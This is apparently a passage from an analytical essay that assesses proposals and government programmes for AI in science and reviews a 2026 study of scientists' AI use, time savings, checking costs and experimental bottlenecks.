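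The authors concede that AI will probably not reduce inequality in science without long-term investment in poorer regions. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) found that AlphaFold 2 widened the citation gap between more and less cited researchers. The authors also argue that AI's effect on emissions will depend mostly on what people use it for, such as improving batteries or power grids. This is possible but speculative.

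### Four proposals, and what governments have done

The authors said in a 2024 essay that no country had a comprehensive strategy for AI in science, and they made four proposals. The US and British governments have since taken similar steps, though there is no evidence that the essay prompted them.

The first proposal is named after David Hilbert, who published 23 unsolved mathematical problems in 1900. Governments, funders and AI laboratories would invite scientists to nominate the most important problems suited to AI, and a major new global fund would pay for work on them. Scientists would explain why each problem matters, why others may neglect it, what data are missing and how to measure progress. The best ideas would become competitions.

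The closest parallel is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The US Department of Energy listed 26 problems in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). More than 15 agencies developed the fuller list of 33 in the department's *Genesis Mission*, which ranges from childhood cancer and fusion to the design of weapon components. The programme is national, and there is no global fund. Its targets vary in precision. The challenge on drugs aims to halve development time in ten years, while the one on chronic disease has no numerical target. The think tank IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* recommends measurable outcomes, as the 2024 essay did.

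Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported commitments of over $5 billion across 278 projects. By November the Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, had spent months asking Congress for more, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported that Gil denied his office was diverting other research funds to the programme. The dispute matters for the essay's argument because the essay relies on continued support for research without AI to address the risk to creativity.

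The second proposal is an international network of "data observatories". Expert teams would quickly review the data in each priority field, list what is missing and identify useful datasets that scientists can't obtain. Researchers with public grants would have to deposit laboratory results that they now throw away. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), with up to £137 million in funding, includes an open call for dataset proposals and three to five pilots to collect "dark data" such as failed experiments. The government also aims to store all useful data from experiments at its research agency's facilities by 2030. The strategy generally prioritises creating new datasets over improving old ones. techUK's *UK government launches AI for Science Strategy* describes one example, £8 million for data on how proteins bind to possible drugs. This supports the strategy's first mission,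 which is to be able, by 2030, to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days.

Third, the authors want every postgraduate science student to have access to an introductory AI course, as many do for statistics. The British strategy makes the same comparison with statistics, but its numerical target is for at least 1,000 doctoral researchers to start specialist training over five years, which would produce experts but not reach most students.

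The last proposal is for governments to invest in metascience, the study of how research is done. They would quickly find out who uses AI well, which models they use and what stops others, and would experiment with new kinds of research institution, such as the focused research organisation, which tackles a single problem too large for a university team and not profitable enough for a company. Britain's Metascience Unit has funded 18 early-career fellows to study how AI is changing research and plans a national survey of its use. This proposal has the strongest case of the four, because governments could use it to find out whether the others work. The authors give no costs or expected benefits for any of them.

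DeepMind would also gain from most of this agenda, since it can train its models on public data and trained scientists can use them. This gain isn't a reason to reject the agenda, since the Protein Data Bank was valuable to biologists long before AlphaFold, but it does raise the question of how much companies should pay. The authors suggest sharing the cost of the most ambitious datasets with industry and philanthropy, but don't say in what proportion.

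### Which judgements have aged

Mateos-Garcia and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that scientific assistants based on LLMs made a "relatively small contribution" to a narrow range of tasks, such as literature reviews. They thought AI still struggled to match the deeper creativity and reasoning of human scientists and would need further breakthroughs to do so. Their examples of progress included two DeepMind systems that had solved four of six problems in a mathematics competition for school students. Those judgements are now out of date, most clearly in mathematics, where AI has since proved famous open conjectures. By November 2025, the UK government already described AI agents that could propose testable hypotheses and design experiments.

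It is still unclear whether AI will increase demand for scientists, as they forecast. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, although the juniors who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects. Demand for research could therefore grow while fewer people get their first job in it.

The authors' caution about physical experiments has held up better. They expected AI to have more trouble speeding up work that involves complicated laboratory tasks, human volunteers or long waits. Robots have made some of this work faster. One at the University of Liverpool ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. But robots can't shorten a trial that has to follow a disease for five years.

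## What the 2026 study of scientists' AI use found

In September 2026, Mateos-Garcia and 17 co-authors published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study of how scientists use AI and which parts of their work it has not made faster. He led the study with Mihai Codreanu and Alex Imas. It found that AI saves scientists hours on analysis and writing, but that experiments and checking increasingly hold them back.

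Earlier research relied mostly on scientometrics, which measures science using data on papers, citations, authors and institutions. But papers come out long after the work is done, and authors often don't say they used AI. The companies that run AI models can see people using them in real time, so the study provides some of the evidence that the 2024 essay urged governments to collect.

### Three sources of data

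The first source is a sample of about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's LLM. Most had nothing to do with research, so the researchers filtered them in three stages. First, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) removed conversations that were educational or unrelated to work. A second filter kept those typical of the occupations where most research takes place. Those occupations include non-scientists, so a final classifier picked out scientific work using the OECD's standard definition of research. About 360,000 conversations remained, or 2.4% of the sample, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study.

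Anthropic tested a similar classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts, and it chose the right scientific field 83% of the time but the right task only 69% of the time, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. Figures for broad kinds of work are therefore more reliable than figures for particular tasks.

The second source is an inventory of 2,690 specialised models, such as AlphaFold, with data on how often other researchers cite them. The third is a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain, recruited through online panels. As Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, these panels may have attracted scientists who use AI more often than average.

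The study compared the three by matching each to one list of scientific tasks, which the research group MIT FutureTech developed and broke down by subfield. This detail reduces the apparent overlap between LLMs and specialised models. Both seem to do "data analysis", for example, but the list separates running a statistical test from predicting a protein's shape.

### Who uses AI, and for what

Of the scientists surveyed, 46.6% used some form of AI every day, and another 30.6% used it every week. The Gemini data, which don't depend on who joined an online panel, also show heavy use. DeepTech reports that six research-heavy occupations had a share of Gemini use about 1.8 times their share of employment. For the core scientific occupations, it was 2.7 times.

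Data analysis and modelling made up about 42% of the scientific conversations with Gemini. That proportion may reflect Gemini as much as science, because studies of rival products found a different mix. At OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in *Science at the Frontier*, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis was the subject of 33.7% of sessions in Anthropic's general products and 48.1% of sessions in its coding tool. The companies also define their categories differently, but in all three studies most use is for work that a scientist does at a computer.

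Codreanu and colleagues call LLMs and specialised models complements. A biologist might use an LLM to search the literature and write code, and AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure. The inventory and the Gemini data support this division of labour, but it doesn't prove that the two are complements in the economic sense, which means that making one cheaper or better raises demand for the other. That would take evidence that scientists used specialised models more after LLMs improved. Such an increase is plausible because AI agents, which are LLM systems that can plan and use tools, can now run specialised models for scientists who don't know how.

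### Almost seven hours a week

About three-quarters of the scientists surveyed said that AI saved them time, and the average saving was 6.9 hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. According to DeepTech, nearly 30% went into producing more research, about 20% into experiments and data collection, and about 20% into harder problems.

Saving 6.9 hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33.1 hours, which is 21% faster. That would be a large gain for any profession, but it is much smaller than the gains people report for single tasks. According to Xu's (2026) Chinese article *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, the 251 scientists who answered OpenAI's survey thought they completed research tasks almost twice as fast with AI.

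Both figures are people's own estimates. Xu quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts them because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. Trials that timed the work have given mixed results. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) contrasts one in which programmers finished a task in 56% less time with another in which experienced developers took 19% longer. Both trials used older AI tools and neither tested scientists, so they can't be used to correct the 6.9-hour figure, but they are a reason to run a timed trial in laboratories before basing a growth forecast on the survey.

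### The cost of checking

Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves 6.9 hours and spends a quarter of that time checking is left with 5.2 hours. In OpenAI's survey, about 45% said that the need to check or correct answers limited AI's value.

These are the first good figures on the supervision costs that Mateos-Garcia wrote about in 2017. The costs are lower than his argument might suggest. Just over half of the scientists who save time lose no more than a quarter of the gain to checking. But he expected supervision costs to become a serious problem as the volume of decisions grew, and a scientist reviewing a chatbot's output still has little to check. Agents that run analyses overnight will produce far more to review.

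The survey measured the hours saved and the hours spent checking, but a full account also needs the number of errors that people missed. *Counting the Bandages* proposes a way to include these errors, using a "breakeven defect cost", the cost of a missed error at which a tool stops being worthwhile. If a tool saves five hours on a task but adds a 10% chance of an error that nobody catches, it is worth using only if such an error would take less than 50 hours to put right. A clumsy sentence in a grant report would take far less time than that, while a wrong dose in an animal study could take far more.

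### Why faster tasks don't make science equally fast

About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments. According to DeepTech, the most common main bottleneck was physical experiments and data collection, named by 24% of respondents overall and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. Three-quarters of respondents named something else, so no single investment would help everyone.

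A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows why a bottleneck matters so much. It is an illustration and not an estimate from the study. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

If a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on analysis and writing, and AI makes that work ten times faster, the 40 days become 4. The other 60 days don't change, so the project takes 64 days and is 1.56 times as fast. Even if AI did the analysis and writing instantly, the project would take 60 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 1.67 times. If the team spends a quarter of the 36 days it saved on checking, the project takes 73 days and the speed-up falls to 1.37 times.

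| Share of the work AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Once AI is fairly good at a task, the share of the work it can do matters more than its speed. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 28.6% of their research time gathering data. If everything else became instant, research would be at most 3.5 times as fast. In Anthropic's own economic model, according to Park, research output in statistics and computer science might be about double with current AI, and 15 or 16 times as high if AI took over every step that isn't physical. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

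The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people keep dividing their work in the same way. The scientists surveyed put about a fifth of the time they saved into experiments and data collection, which eases the bottleneck where labs are short of people. It does little where they lack equipment or where the work is mostly waiting, as with a cell culture that may need an hour of attention and three weeks in an incubator.

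Great progress on some tasks can therefore have a modest effect on economic growth. Output per person in the US has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. In the simplest models, growth is proportional to the amount of research, so making all research 1.56 times as fast would raise growth from 2% to about 3.1%, and making it ten times as fast would raise it to 20%. If ideas also get harder to find, as Bloom and his co-authors argued, either increase would fade, leaving the economy richer but growing no faster. To raise growth for a long time as an "invention of a method of invention", AI would have to keep spreading to more of the work of research, including the physical part.

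### The backlog of untested ideas

In the survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. DeepTech gives a hypothetical example of a laboratory that used to have 10 promising ideas a month and could test 8. With AI, it has 100 ideas and can test 10, so results rise by a quarter while 90 ideas a month go untested.

Having more ideas than it can test may not be wasteful for the laboratory, because it can now choose the best 10 out of 100, where it used to test almost everything it thought of. If AI helps it to choose well, more of its experiments will succeed. If AI's ideas merely sound plausible, choosing among them adds work. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

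There is a little evidence that AI can rank ideas well. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, an agent that proposes and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. But the comparison covered only five drugs, and Google DeepMind picked the example.

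The survey also doesn't show that AI caused the backlogs, since a laboratory that lost staff or funding would report a growing backlog too. AI is still a likely cause. Only 4.2% of the sessions in Anthropic's general products were about generating ideas, but Xu reports that more than two-thirds of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to produce or refine ideas at some point, and a few minutes of that can fill a laboratory's schedule for a year. Faster data analysis also gives scientists new things to test.

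### A pull towards safer questions

More than 60% of the scientists said AI had broadened research or made it more ambitious. Yet nearly half said it encouraged them towards safer, incremental projects, and DeepTech reports that under 30% had become more willing to take risks. According to Gamble, scientists described the ambition as a change in their fields and the caution as a change in their own work, which helps to reconcile these answers. For example, AI can show a chemist a useful method from physics, but the chemist may still choose the project most likely to produce a result.

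The bottleneck could be one cause of the caution. When ideas are plentiful and tests are scarce, a sensible laboratory favours questions with good existing data and a clear measure of success, because they need less new testing. Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers cluster in data-rich areas, and the survey suggests that many scientists feel drawn to these areas themselves. Cheaper experiments would weaken that attraction.

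### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI can advance a field quickly when results are easy to check, as in mathematics. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem in optimisation, and Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* that the proof had passed Lean's checks.

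Even here, other bottlenecks have appeared. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, took a large and expensive deployment of AI agents. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to understand it and work out what follows from it. Thang Luong, who leads work on a DeepMind system for proving theorems, calls this "proof indigestion".

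Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so to check whether a predicted protein works, they have to make it and test it in a living system. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of their saved time on validation. James Zou of Stanford, who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that robots can handle some chemistry experiments but that work with animals is much harder. Some laboratory checks are getting cheaper, however. DeepTech describes a $20 million automated laboratory at Northwestern University that is due to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years.

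Another slow step in every field is waiting for other people to read and judge the results. On 1 October 2026, the paper-sharing site arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called this a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. ArXiv's moderators screen papers but don't referee them, so the cap is direct evidence of strain on screening only. But many of those papers go on to journals, where reviewers are already using AI. Xu reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, though many journals restrict or ban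 this.

### Who should pay for more testing

Of the study's 18 authors, 15 list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer. There is little sign that the authors hid bad news about their own product, since the findings on checking are unfavorable to AI and OpenAI's survey had similar results. But every AI company benefits from the idea that its models are ready and the laboratories are too slow, so agreement between the two rivals can't rule out a shared bias.

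Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on science will depend partly on investment in removing the new bottlenecks. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay published two months earlier, gives more detailed advice. It has no named authors, and Mateos-Garcia is one of 16 experts thanked for interviews or comments, so the advice is the company's, not his. DeepMind wants governments to give all scientists access to AI agents, make public data easier for agents to use, let peer reviewers use agents, and pay for more experiments. To support those experiments, it suggests opening public laboratories to researchers who need to test AI's predictions and building shared automated laboratories that no single university could afford.

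DeepMind would gain from wider access and better data, as it would from its 2024 proposals. The case for more experiments depends less on trusting the company, because it follows from calculating how bottlenecks limit the overall speed-up. In the 100-day project example, replacing an AI that is ten times faster with an instant one would raise the speed-up from 1.56 times to 1.67 times. Keeping the same AI and halving the 60 days of other work would raise it to 2.94 times.
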